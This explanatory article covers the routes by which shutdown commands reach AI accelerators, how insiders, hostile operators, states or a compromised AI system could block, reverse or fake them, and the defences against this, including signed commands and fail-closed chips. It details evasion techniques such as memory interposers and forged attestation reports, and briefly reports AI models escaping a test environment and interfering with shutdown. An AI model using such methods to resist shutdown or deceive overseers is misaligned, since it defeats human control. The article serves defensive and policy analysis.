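# Blocking shutdown commands to AI hardware through local access, and the hardware defences

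## How a shutdown command reaches an AI chip

Large AI models run on accelerators, which are chips built for heavy arithmetic, such as data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). A shutdown command is a message or signal meant to make these chips stop computing. An engineer may send one because a job has gone wrong, or a company may send one because one of its models is attacking other people's computers. The command passes through several machines on its way to the chip, each owned or maintained by someone. A person with local access, meaning control of a machine by hand or through privileged software running on it, may be able to stop the command from arriving or taking effect. Existing hardware defences against this include chips that start only with approved software, components that report what software a machine has started, and enclosures that react when opened. Researchers have also proposed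 chips that stop by themselves when their permission to run expires.

American politicians began to call for shutdown commands in earnest in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the means of shutting down any model that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown and fine companies up to $20 million a day for defying it. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep.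 Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch in the companies' hands. Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track it on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul objected (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later (date from ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*). In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, but did not require a kill switch (CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026)). He announced the resulting proposals in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*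 (2026). They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, but they have no legal force until the legislature acts. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### From the order to the power supply

For example, somebody may decide that a training run on 1,024 accelerators must stop. With eight accelerators per server, a common arrangement, the run occupies 128 servers.

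Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, but the department would get no direct access to the developer's servers. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order and then confirm that it had done so. A government order would therefore start as a message to the company's staff. Inside a company, the alarm may come from software. At OpenAI, an AI monitor follows the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and alerts staff when an agent (a model that takes actions on its own) seems to be doing something dangerous. Responders must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes this procedure and reports OpenAI's own estimate, made after the Hugging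 Face breach, that the monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

The operator, the company that runs the machines, acts next. It may be the developer or a cloud provider that rents the machines out. An engineer enters the stop order at a console, and the data-centre network carries it to the job scheduler, the program that decides which job runs on which servers. The scheduler looks up the run's 128 servers and sends each one an instruction to end its share of the work.

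In each server, the instruction goes to the host, the ordinary computer that sends work to the accelerators. The host's operating system signals the training program to exit, usually allows it a short time to save its progress, and ends it by force if it is still running after that. The driver, the software through which the host passes work to the accelerators, then clears what remains. The accelerators sit idle with the power on. They stop computing because the host no longer sends them work, and no shutdown command reaches them, so whoever controls the host controls whether they stop.

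A shutdown command can also bypass the host. Data-centre servers generally have a management controller, a small separate computer on the server board that can monitor, restart or power off the server. It usually has its own network connection and runs on standby power, so an engineer can reach it even when the host has stopped responding. When the engineer sends the command, the controller switches off the server's main power, including the supply to the accelerators. Staff can also cut the power at the rack or at the breaker for a whole hall.

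Cutting grid power may not shut down a data centre, because data centres keep batteries and generators for outages. The Indian Express (2026) reports that many experts think an AI kill switch is impractical, partly because of these backup systems and partly because AI systems are spread over many data centres. Companies can turn off individual servers, as Axios reports, but there is no single switch for all of them.

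A large shutdown consists of many small shutdowns, and some of them may fail. How much a failure matters depends on the job. In a training run, the servers constantly exchange results, so if 127 of 128 servers stop, the last one will usually stall too. When a company is serving a finished model to customers, each server or small group of servers may hold a complete copy of the model, so one that misses the command can keep answering requests by itself.

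### What stops, and what a restart undoes

People use "shutdown" for at least three results: the job stops, the power goes off, or the chip itself blocks computation. They differ most in how easily someone can reverse them.

If a shutdown command stops only the job, everything needed to run it again is still in place. Large training runs regularly save copies of the model's state, called checkpoints, and anyone allowed to submit jobs to the scheduler can restart from the latest one without rebooting a server. Operators often set their schedulers to relaunch failed jobs automatically so that training resumes after a hardware fault. The scheduler will also relaunch a job stopped by a shutdown command until someone turns that setting off.

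No program can run on a chip without power, even one that evades software controls. Losing power also erases the copy of the model in the accelerator's working memory, which needs power to hold its contents. The machine and the checkpoints on disk survive, so the operator can reload the model and carry on once the power is back and the servers have started. Many servers can be configured to start on their own when power returns.

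A chip's own circuits or firmware can block it from computing even when it has power and work to do. A restart removes the block if the chip records it only in working memory, which the restart wipes. The block survives both a restart and a move to another building if the record is in permanent memory, or if the chip needs a valid permission every time it starts. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should need an operating licence of this sort. Axios notes that versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank thinks they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

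The current bills would require much less than that. According to Anadolu Agency, the AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the ability to stop a model from processing new requests, restrict or end users' access, block suspicious accounts, reduce the system's computing power, disable single capabilities, and shut the model down completely. A company could do all of this with today's chips by stopping jobs and cutting power. An order would have to be proportionate, so officials might limit access first and order a full shutdown only later.

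Some companies sell kill switches that do not act on the hardware. According to Axios, the "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, blocks the credentials an AI agent needs to do its work. The agent loses access to other systems, but the accelerators behind it may continue to compute. Even this milder control seems to be rare. The software company Kiteworks had forecast that 60% of organisations would lack a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time in 2026, but the figure was 79% in its survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, which ITPro cites.

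### How a machine checks a command

If a machine obeyed stop and resume commands from anyone, saboteurs could shut it down and anyone could reverse a legitimate shutdown. The machine therefore needs a way to tell genuine commands from forged ones, and the methods for this recur in nearly every hardware defence.

Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device that starts and controls it. Accelerators and management controllers each have their own firmware, which usually carries out the checks.

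A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The standard function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into a 256-bit hash, and changing one character of the input gives an unrecognisably different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

A digital signature is a number that the sender computes from a message's hash using a private key, which only the sender holds. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot use that key to create one.

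A nonce is a number used once. The receiver picks it and checks that the reply contains it, which shows that the reply is not a recording of an older one.

The root of trust is the component that everyone has to assume works correctly, because all later checks depend on it. It is typically a small piece of code, or a key, that the manufacturer fixes in the chip.

Suppose a server's controller holds the operator's public key and has just sent the operator the nonce 80431. The operator's signing computer writes the message "STOP accelerator 17, nonce 80431", hashes it, signs the hash with the operator's private key, and sends the message and signature to the controller. The controller hashes the message it received, uses the public key to check that the signature matches that hash, and checks that the nonce is the one it issued. If both checks pass, it stops accelerator 17.

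If someone on the network changes 17 to 18, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. If someone records the message and resends it the next day, the signature is still valid, but the controller rejects the message because it now requires a different nonce. This protection is minor for a stop command but matters a great deal for a "RESUME" command, because anyone who could replay a recorded "RESUME" could cancel any later shutdown.

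In this example, someone who can replace the public key in the controller with their own can sign commands that pass every check, and someone who can replace the controller's firmware can remove the checks. Designers therefore try to anchor both the key and the firmware in a root of trust that local staff cannot rewrite. In everyday operation, many data-centre commands are unsigned and rely on a login and an encrypted connection to the next machine. Signing the command itself gives stronger assurance because the signature remains valid however many machines pass the message on. All of these checks apply only to commands that arrive, so they don't prevent someone from blocking a command.

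### Who owns each switch

A shutdown command passes through several machines between the console and the chip, and these may belong to different companies. Ownership is central to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper's model is the emergency shutdown system of a refinery or chemical plant, which halts a process when conditions become hazardous. It describes a range of "intervention levels", from the hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which a model acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people or organisations with technical control of the switch there, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The researchers caution that the levels correspond only roughly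 to the real layers of an AI system.

At each level, an owner can act narrowly or broadly. On the network, they can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. In the physical infrastructure, they can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, which would disrupt the building's other users far more.

Under this scheme, the developer of the run on 1,024 accelerators may control little of the route. If it rents its computing, it might only be able to cancel its own job. The cloud provider would run the hosts and the management controllers, and if the provider leases its space, a landlord might control the breakers. An order to the developer alone could then stop the job but not cut the power. California's proposals take some account of this. Developers would have to work out their shutdown protocols with cloud providers, and independent bodies would test the protocols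 periodically, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

Which switch to use depends on the incident. If a criminal misuses a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest filtering addresses, limiting access to the model, blocking the software that lets it use tools, or disconnecting chips. If an agent has escaped without the deploying company's knowledge, responders may need to use several broader switches at once and coordinate more with their owners. Whoever gives the order has to know where the incident originates, which effective measure is least disruptive, who owns it and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

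It is hard to verify from a console that a job has ended, because the report ordinarily comes from the scheduler or the host, and a person who controls those machines could send the same report while the job continues. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, federal officials could use audits, operational data, on-site inspections or other forensic reviews to establish whether a company had complied.

Finding the origin can be even harder. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is already on phones, on laptops and across data-centre networks, and that "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". According to Al Bayan, the California proposals acknowledge that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable. Whoever runs those servers controls the switches, and may be the person the command is meant to stop.

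## Who could block the command, and what local access gives them

A technician who can unplug a server has local access to it, and so does an administrator in another country who can run any program on it. Local access can be divided into five levels: privileged software on the host, ports and cables, the circuit board with its memory connections, the chip package, and the circuits on the die, the piece of silicon inside the package. An attacker generally needs more skill and equipment at each successive level.

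### The ladder of access

Anyone with administrator rights on the host can see which jobs are running and read data on its way to the accelerators. They can also discard the scheduler's instruction to stop, restart a job that someone else has ended, or change what the host reports. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) points out that such an attacker may get at the host's data without attacking the accelerator. Someone who already has these rights needs almost no effort per machine, since a program that works on one host will usually work on every similar one.

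Software attacks occasionally reach much deeper than the host. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the secret from which the processor derives the keys it uses to sign reports about itself. Lee and colleagues also mention remote attacks that misuse a chip's power-monitoring software to take measurements that would normally need instruments beside the chip.

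Someone standing at the rack can unplug power and network cables, including the management controller's network cable, or plug in their own device. They can also watch the traffic on a cable, although encryption normally hides everything except its timing and volume. Unplugging a cable takes seconds and costs nothing, but it is conspicuous because the server disappears from the operator's monitoring. It therefore suits an attacker who is the operator or does not mind the operator noticing.

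With the server open, an attacker can reach the connections between its chips, including those to the memory modules and the firmware storage, and the wires that carry power and reset signals. Most published prices for work at this level come from attacks on trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a processor designed to keep data secret even from the machine's administrator. The attacker fits a small device, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer built for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but the attacker must also have compromised the kernel, the core of the operating system. Researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven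 built a different interposer, Battering RAM, for less than 50 euros. Their earlier attack, BadRAM, used $10 of equipment, SecurityWeek reports, and Intel and AMD have since issued software fixes for it.

The processor makers do not promise to stop the newer attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for the product, and Intel (2025) also treats them as out of scope. A real fix would require redesigning the memory encryption inside the processor, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for one as unrealistic. The same paper notes that machines in guarded data centres are better protected because somebody has to install the interposer by hand. This protection is lost if the guards work for the attacker.

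All of these devices attack the memory of the server's main processor. Many accelerators keep their main memory inside the chip package, where, as Lee and colleagues observe, an attacker has no exposed connection to tap. But a chip may also rely on storage elsewhere on the board. *Hello Again* (2026) describes attacks on a counter that can only go up, which a computer uses to detect when someone has restored an old copy of its stored data. The target was a laptop, and the attack required a custom circuit board and considerable technical effort. If an AI chip kept its record of a shutdown in similar storage, an attacker might be able to use the same kind of attack to restore a copy from before the shutdown.

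An attacker with access to the chip package can measure the chip's power use or electromagnetic radiation, which vary with the data being processed and can reveal secret keys. They can also briefly disturb its power or clock signal to make the chip skip an instruction, such as a security check. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering review of proposed controls on AI chips, Ansari (2026) judges that commercially available tools are enough for such attacks on small security circuits.

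To work on the die itself, an attacker opens the package and uses the same instruments that chip makers use to look for manufacturing faults. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) lists ion beams that mill into the chip and optical probes, both of which can help an attacker read out its logic and memory. An ion beam can also alter circuits, including, in principle, a circuit that halts the chip. The instruments commonly cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and each chip requires expert work. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that electron microscopes and ion-beam machines are getting cheaper. But chip features are shrinking and the layers of wiring are multiplying, which makes the right spot harder to find.

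### Four ways a command can fail

An attacker can defeat a command, such as the signed order to stop accelerator 17, at four points.

A shutdown command may not arrive because someone has unplugged the cable or a machine on the route has dropped the message. Most of today's accelerators keep computing when they receive no commands, so an attacker can block a shutdown without touching the chip.

The controller may receive the command but reject it because an attacker has replaced its public key or firmware. The same weakness threatens chips that shut themselves down. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a scheme in which an AI chip halts unless it holds an unused licence from a regulator, and notes that an attacker who could load other firmware would bypass it entirely.

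The chip may keep running even if the controller accepts the command. Petrie's list of attacks includes disabling the part that halts the chip and tampering with the meter that counts its work, so that the count never reaches its limit. The power will also stay on if the controller orders it off but someone has bypassed the switch. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that sophisticated physical attacks on a single weak point could defeat off-switches in firmware.

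Finally, a hostile host can send a false status message, so that the console shows accelerator 17 as stopped when it is still running. Signed reports are harder to fake, but Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to sign reports about its own state, and used it to sign false ones. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, while running work with none of the protection that the report described. They were trying to break data protection and did not test a shutdown, but an operator who relied on the same kind of report to confirm a shutdown could be deceived in the same way.

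An attacker needs only one of the first three failures to keep the chip running. A false report gives the attacker more time, because staff who believe that a machine has stopped will not unplug it. The failures also need different defences. For example, a better network helps deliver the command but does nothing about a bypassed power switch.

### Why protection against theft is not enough

Most hardware-security work tries to prevent theft. RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can use the model with almost no restrictions. They can also run the stolen copy somewhere the shutdown command doesn't reach. But someone can block a shutdown without stealing the model or reading any secret.

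Lee and colleagues divide security into confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody can alter the data or the computation unnoticed) and availability (the machine works when its users need it). Attacks on availability normally try to bring a machine down, but in a shutdown the defender wants it off and the attacker wants to keep it running. Memory encryption is valuable against a thief, but it works just as well on a server that is still running after a shutdown command.

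Integrity matters most for shutdown because an attacker succeeds by altering whatever checks, carries out or reports the command. Confidentiality matters for a few secrets, such as the private keys that sign commands or a machine's reports. Showing that an attacker can read customer data from memory is therefore little evidence that they could block a shutdown, unless the same method also exposes one of those keys.

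Chip makers have mostly built security features to protect the user's data from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues point out that when a feature is meant to make the user comply with rules, the user may be the attacker. The user owns the machine, has the right to open it, and can spend months studying it.

### The attackers

A thief or smuggler takes the chips to a place they choose, where the former operator's network and management systems no longer reach the chips. Only something inside the chips could then shut them down. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) reports that smugglers were already moving AI chips in January 2024.

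An insider works at the site, often with only some levels of access. A technician may have the rack keys but not the administrator password, while an administrator may have the password but no reason to enter the data hall. Insiders generally have to work quickly and leave no trace, because they could lose their jobs and colleagues might restore the command's route.

CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone trying to get round a chip's controls, including an otherwise ordinary company evading regulation. An operator who refuses a shutdown order has the keys, the passwords and the staff. A state that has seized the site has these too, and may bring its own laboratories. It can force the staff to explain the system and hand over their credentials.

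An AI system that has taken control of a host cannot unplug a cable or fit an interposer unless it gets a person to do it. It can, however, act on thousands of hosts at once and faster than the staff can respond. Researchers have reported that some AI models interfered with shutdown in tests.

Ansari sorts human adversaries into three tiers by their resources. The first tier consists of commercial actors who want to avoid licensing costs or reporting rules, and who mostly look for flaws in firmware and software. Ansari thinks current techniques could in principle deal with them, but quotes another RAND report's warning that existing GPU security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The second tier consists of well-resourced groups outside government that operate where the law does not interfere with them, and that can physically attack selected chips.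 The third tier consists of states with semiconductor laboratories. They can open a chip, probe it and edit its circuits.

Memory attacks are cheap enough to cast some doubt on the line between the first two tiers. Chuang and colleagues argue that hobbyists could build an interposer like theirs from second-hand equipment, and a company that owns AI servers can certainly afford one. Commercial actors may avoid physical attacks because they fear getting caught. The CNAS report accounts for this by distinguishing three settings. Attackers in a "minimally adversarial" setting spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. Those in a "covertly adversarial" setting spend a good deal but still hide what they do. Those in an "openly adversarial" setting spend heavily and do not care who finds out. An operator who has publicly refused a shutdown order is in the openly adversarial setting, whatever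 their budget.

Ansari argues that hardware protection need not be perfect. It should make evasion cost more than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and should leave evidence when a state tampers with its chips, much as international nuclear inspections aim to detect cheating. That standard is reasonable for a treaty under which inspectors return every few months. It is not enough in an emergency, because evidence that someone blocked the command would come too late to stop the machine.

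### How many chips an attack reaches

Petrie considers attacks most worrying when someone can apply them cheaply to thousands of chips. A large training run needs many accelerators working together, so an attacker who blocks the command on three of them by hand gains very little. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for states to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one.

This reasoning is strongest at the die, where each chip needs laboratory work, and weaker at the circuit board. Fitting a $1,000 interposer to each of the 128 servers in the example run would cost $128,000. At three minutes per server, one person could do it in about six and a half hours. Eight-accelerator servers typically cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, so the interposers would add little to the cost of the equipment. Physical changes to boards can also become routine factory work. O'Gara and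 colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines rebuilding consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres.

Sometimes an attacker has to break only one machine to compromise many. With the key from a single Intel processor, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports for any other. Similarly, once an attacker finds a flaw in firmware, software can exploit it on every chip that has the same version. Whether an attack scales therefore depends on whether its result can be reused.

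Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states. Someone who inserts a hidden circuit during design or manufacture can affect a whole production run and may never need access to the data centre. Lee and colleagues explain that such a circuit can escape factory tests by acting only rarely.

The number of chips also matters less once the model is trained, since one server may hold a complete copy. If that model is the danger, blocking the command on one server may be enough, so the command has to reach every running copy. Petrie was writing about unregulated training, where the attacker needs many chips.

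### Two test cases

Two situations put very different demands on the hardware. Both concern the same 128 servers.

In Case A, the operator wants the machines to stop but the host software is hostile. An intruder or an AI system has administrator rights on all 128 hosts, so it can ignore the scheduler, restart the job and falsely report that everything has ended. The staff still control the network, the building, the power and the rack keys. They can send commands by routes that avoid the host, and if those fail they can switch the servers off by hand. Because they cannot trust anything the host reports, they need a separate way to check whether the machines have stopped. Data centres already meter their power use, which Ansari describes as a coarse guide to how much computing is going on, and the reading should drop sharply if 1,024 accelerators stop. If the hostile software can spread from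 the host to the management controller, the staff lose their main remote route around the host and have to go to the racks.

In Case B, the operator has received a valid order and refuses it. The operator may be a company defying its government or a state that has seized a foreign company's site. They hold the rack keys and have generators in case someone cuts the grid supply. They have also cut the outside networks, so no command can arrive that way, and nobody inside will carry one out. They can work on any rung of the ladder for as long as they hold the building, and have no reason to hide the work. People outside cannot tell whether the machines have stopped, because a disconnected site sends no signal either way. Unless they send someone in, they can rely only on what the manufacturer built into the chips before the dispute began.

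## Why delivery of a shutdown command cannot be guaranteed

In Case B, people outside the building cannot get a command to the machines inside. No method of sending a message can guarantee that it arrives when an opponent controls every route to the receiver, so a faster network or stronger cryptography would not solve the problem.

### The argument

The controller that shuts down an accelerator can act only on the messages it has received, the data in its memory, its clock and its sensors, so it cannot carry out a command that never reaches it.

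The attacker can discard every message. In Case B this takes no skill, since the operator owns the cables.

AI hardware may also receive no shutdown command for ordinary reasons. A training run can last for weeks without anyone wanting to stop it, and a network fault or planned maintenance can cut a server off for hours.

On one possible afternoon, everyone is happy for accelerator 17 to run, so nobody sends an order. On another, the operator's head office sends a signed stop order at 14:00 and repeats it every minute, but the attacker discards every copy. In both cases, the controller has the same stored data, clock reading and sensor readings at 15:00, and it has received no new messages.

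The controller's action is *f(h)*, where *h* is all the information it has at that moment and *f* is the rule in its firmware. Any deterministic rule the programmers choose gives the same result for the same input, and *h* is the same on both afternoons. If the controller continues on the quiet afternoon, it therefore continues on the other one too. Adding chance to the rule does not help, because the odds of stopping would also be the same on both afternoons.

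A fail-open device keeps running when it receives no signal, so it will keep running if someone blocks the shutdown command. This does not make shutdown impossible, because a designer can instead choose a fail-closed device, which stops when it receives no signal. A fail-closed device will sometimes also stop when no signal arrives for some harmless reason.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie likewise states that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown locations, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. He gives this as his reason for designing a chip that stops by default, in a single sentence without a proof or an experiment. The comparison of the two afternoons supports him, and it doesn't depend on the location being unknown, because the location of the building in Case B is public.

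### What signatures and encryption leave open

The controller can check a signature or a nonce only after the order has arrived.

Sending the stop order in the same encrypted stream as routine traffic helps a little more, because an attacker on the cable may be unable to pick it out and may have to block everything, which is easier to notice. That matters to an insider who wants to stay hidden, but an operator who has openly refused an order can cut the whole connection.

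Security researchers routinely assume an attacker with this much control over the network. Dolev and Yao introduced the model in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983), where they asked whether a "saboteur" could discover a secret message even if nobody could break the encryption. Their saboteur can obtain any message on the network, start conversations as an ordinary user, and block a reply and send something else in its place.

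In one example, Alice sends Bob an encrypted message, and Bob confirms receipt by sending the contents back, encrypted for whoever is listed as the sender. A saboteur intercepts Alice's message and forwards it under his own name, so Bob returns the contents in a form that the saboteur can read. Alice and Bob can prevent this by putting the sender's name inside the encrypted text.

No similar repair exists for a message that the saboteur deletes. Dolev and Yao were studying secrecy and left delivery aside, remarking only that other kinds of sabotage could defeat any protocol. Paulson (2022) explains in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that nobody can prove a protocol will ever finish, because the saboteur can delete messages. Researchers can prove only that it does nothing unsafe while it runs, such as accepting a forged order.

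This attacker is deliberately extreme. *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* describes it as much stronger than the adversary that researchers usually assume in distributed computing, since every message between honest parties must pass through it. The assumption is realistic for Case B, because whoever holds the building sits between its machines and everyone else, but it is too pessimistic for Case A, where the staff still have routes that avoid the hosts.

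### How this differs from the two generals problem

Computer scientists have a better-known result about unreliable messages. Two allied generals are camped on separate hills and will win only if they attack together. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes an attack at dawn but will not attack until he knows the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation but will not attack until he knows it arrived, and so on.

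No number of messengers can guarantee that both generals attack together. Suppose a plan worked with a fixed number of messages. The sender of the last one would have to attack without knowing whether it had arrived, so the plan would also have to work without that message. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message, so the plan would have to work with no messages at all, which is impossible.

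In the two generals problem, the generals cannot safely agree to attack even if every messenger gets through, because each must be certain that the other will attack. A shutdown doesn't require that certainty, because the chip can stop once it receives one valid stop order, even if the sender never finds out.

Sending a stop order repeatedly protects against random loss, but it doesn't help against an attacker who discards every copy. If a faulty network loses one message in ten at random, six copies of the order will all go missing about once in a million attempts. That is good enough for most purposes, although it would never give the generals certainty.

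The two generals problem applies again when the operator wants confirmation that a shutdown command arrived. If an accelerator doesn't reply, the operator cannot tell whether the command or the reply was lost.

### Other ways to reach the chip

Sending the command by several routes, such as the office network, the management network and a mobile connection, helps a great deal against accidents and against an attacker who controls only some of the routes. In Case A, this may be all the staff need. In Case B, every route ends inside the same building, often at the same circuit board, so the operator can cut them all there.

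A satellite could broadcast the shutdown command across a continent without cables, but the chip would need a receiver and an antenna, which today's AI servers normally lack. The servers also stand in metal racks inside buildings, where satellite signals are faint even without interference. An attacker could disconnect the antenna or enclose it in metal. Petrie mentions satellite links as an emergency way to deliver permissions when the usual network is down. In that case, the person holding the chip wants the message to arrive and has every reason to put the antenna outside.

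A device could also use sensors to detect that someone has isolated or moved it. Some phones already do this. According to Google's *Android’s theft protection features keep your device and data safe*, an Android phone can lock its screen without waiting for a command when it detects motion typical of a thief snatching it and running away, or when it has been offline for a long time.

But these signs are ambiguous. In *Protect your personal data against theft*, Google tells owners to unlock the phone and carry on if ordinary use triggers the motion lock. According to Google's Android theft-protection page, the offline lock works only if the phone was unlocked when it lost its connection, and it can lock the screen only twice in 24 hours. An unnecessary screen lock delays the owner by a few seconds, whereas an unnecessary halt in a large training run would idle all 1,024 accelerators.

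An attacker who controls the room can also fake normal sensor readings. A chip that only checks for a network connection will accept a small private network that doesn't reach the operator. Designers could prevent this by requiring a fresh, signed message from the real operator at regular intervals. The chip would then need permission to keep running, and the sensor would no longer matter much.

Cutting the power from outside is an exception to the argument, because a chip without electricity stops whether or not a command reaches it. However, it is difficult to cut every supply. The site can fall back on its generators, but they need fuel. The 128 servers in the example would draw roughly 1.3 megawatts before cooling, or ten kilowatts each. A diesel generator burns around a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so the servers would use roughly 8,000 litres a day. A large road tanker could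 supply them for several days, and authorities that control the roads could stop the next one. Outsiders could therefore end Case B by cutting the power, but only slowly, and they could not use this method against a smuggler with a few servers at an unknown address.

### Making silence the signal to stop

The remaining option is to make the chip fail-closed. Suppose it can run for a period *T* after receiving permission, then stops unless a new permission has arrived. To shut it down, the operator stops sending permissions. An attacker who blocks messages can only make the chip stop sooner.

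This works because it relies on a property that engineers may be able to prove, which is that a chip never runs beyond its last valid permission. That is a claim about safe behaviour of the kind Paulson describes, whereas nobody can prove that a stop order will arrive. The operator does not need a reply either, because if everything works as designed, the chip has stopped once *T* has passed since the last permission.

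The chip is guaranteed to stop, but not immediately. An attacker can still block a message ordering it to stop now, so *T* sets the longest time it can go on running. A short *T* limits the damage but turns brief network faults into outages. It also makes it easier for saboteurs to stop the chips by cutting the network.

The guarantee holds only if an attacker can neither forge nor reuse the permission. A signature prevents forgery, and the chip can prevent reuse by issuing a new nonce for each permission.

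The attacker may also target the people who hold the signing key. Paulson recalls Robert Morris, then chief scientist of the US National Security Agency, telling him never to forget "Burglary, Bribery and Blackmail". Paulson considers these irrelevant to cryptographic protocols, but they matter a great deal to a shutdown scheme. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that a stolen signing key would let the thief issue unlimited permissions, and that destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. It recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the key.

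The chip also needs a clock or counter that the attacker cannot reset. If someone can stop the clock or turn it back, a permission for one day can last for a year. The chip cannot rely on the network for the time, because the attacker controls those messages too. Petrie's design counts work instead of time. Each permission adds to an allowance, and each operation uses some of it up. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, so restarting it gains the attacker nothing. With a timer that started afresh at every restart, an attacker could keep extending a permission by restarting the chip shortly before each deadline.

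Finally, the attacker must not be able to bypass the part that stops the chip. Even a perfect permission and a perfect clock achieve nothing if stopping the chip depends on a single wire that the attacker can cut or on software that the attacker has replaced.

### Industrial safety systems

Engineers have long built fail-closed systems for refineries and chemical plants, which Feldgoise and colleagues take as their model. The fuel valve on a furnace is a typical example. A strong spring pushes the valve shut, and compressed air holds it open. A small electrical valve keeps the air in as long as it receives current from the safety controller.

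When the controller detects dangerous pressure, it cuts the current. The air escapes and the spring closes the valve, shutting off the fuel. The valve also closes if a wire breaks, the power fails or the air hose splits. Engineers call this "de-energise to trip". The controller does not have to get a message through in an emergency, because the valve closes when the steady current stops.

Many industrial sensors apply a similar idea to their readings. They send a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, where 4 represents the lowest value on the scale. A broken wire carries no current, so the controller can distinguish a break from a low reading.

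This arrangement can cause false alarms. A single faulty sensor can halt a plant, so designers often install three and trigger a shutdown only when at least two detect a problem. For some equipment, engineers reverse the default. For example, they may require a positive signal to flood a room with fire-extinguishing gas, because releasing it by mistake could injure people. They then have to monitor the wiring and provide backup power, because a cut wire would otherwise disable the protection without anyone noticing.

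These systems show that fail-closed equipment is practical, but engineers designed them mainly for accidents. The steady current carries no signature, so current from any source will keep the valve open. An attacker may also reach the controller, as the intruders behind the Triton malware did at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. A chip held by a hostile operator needs the same fail-closed default, but with much stronger protection.

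### Seized phones

Phones are a closer parallel, because the person holding the device may want to block the owner's command. Someone who loses an Android phone can lock it remotely, but if the phone is offline, it locks only when it reconnects, according to Google. Many phones can also be erased remotely, which police try to prevent when they seize one as evidence.

Someone with physical access to a device can easily block a remote command to it. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered whether the risk of remote wiping justified searching an arrested person's phone without a warrant. According to the Alameda County District Attorney's Office, the Court answered that officers could simply turn the phone off or put it in a Faraday bag, a metal-lined pouch that blocks radio waves. Police do not always take these precautions. In a 2018 case reported in AppleInsider's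 *Drive-by shooting suspect remotely wipes iPhone X, catches extra charges*, officers said a suspect had remotely erased her phone after they seized it.

Investigators prefer to leave a seized phone on. Once the owner has entered the passcode after a start, the phone keeps some of its decryption keys available, even when the screen is locked. A restart discards those keys and makes the data much harder to extract. Forensic Magazine's *Isolating Devices to Preserve Evidence* therefore recommends airplane mode when no shielded bag or box is available, since it blocks a wipe command without losing the keys. Police want the phone to stay on but receive nothing, and an operator who has refused a shutdown order wants the same of a chip.

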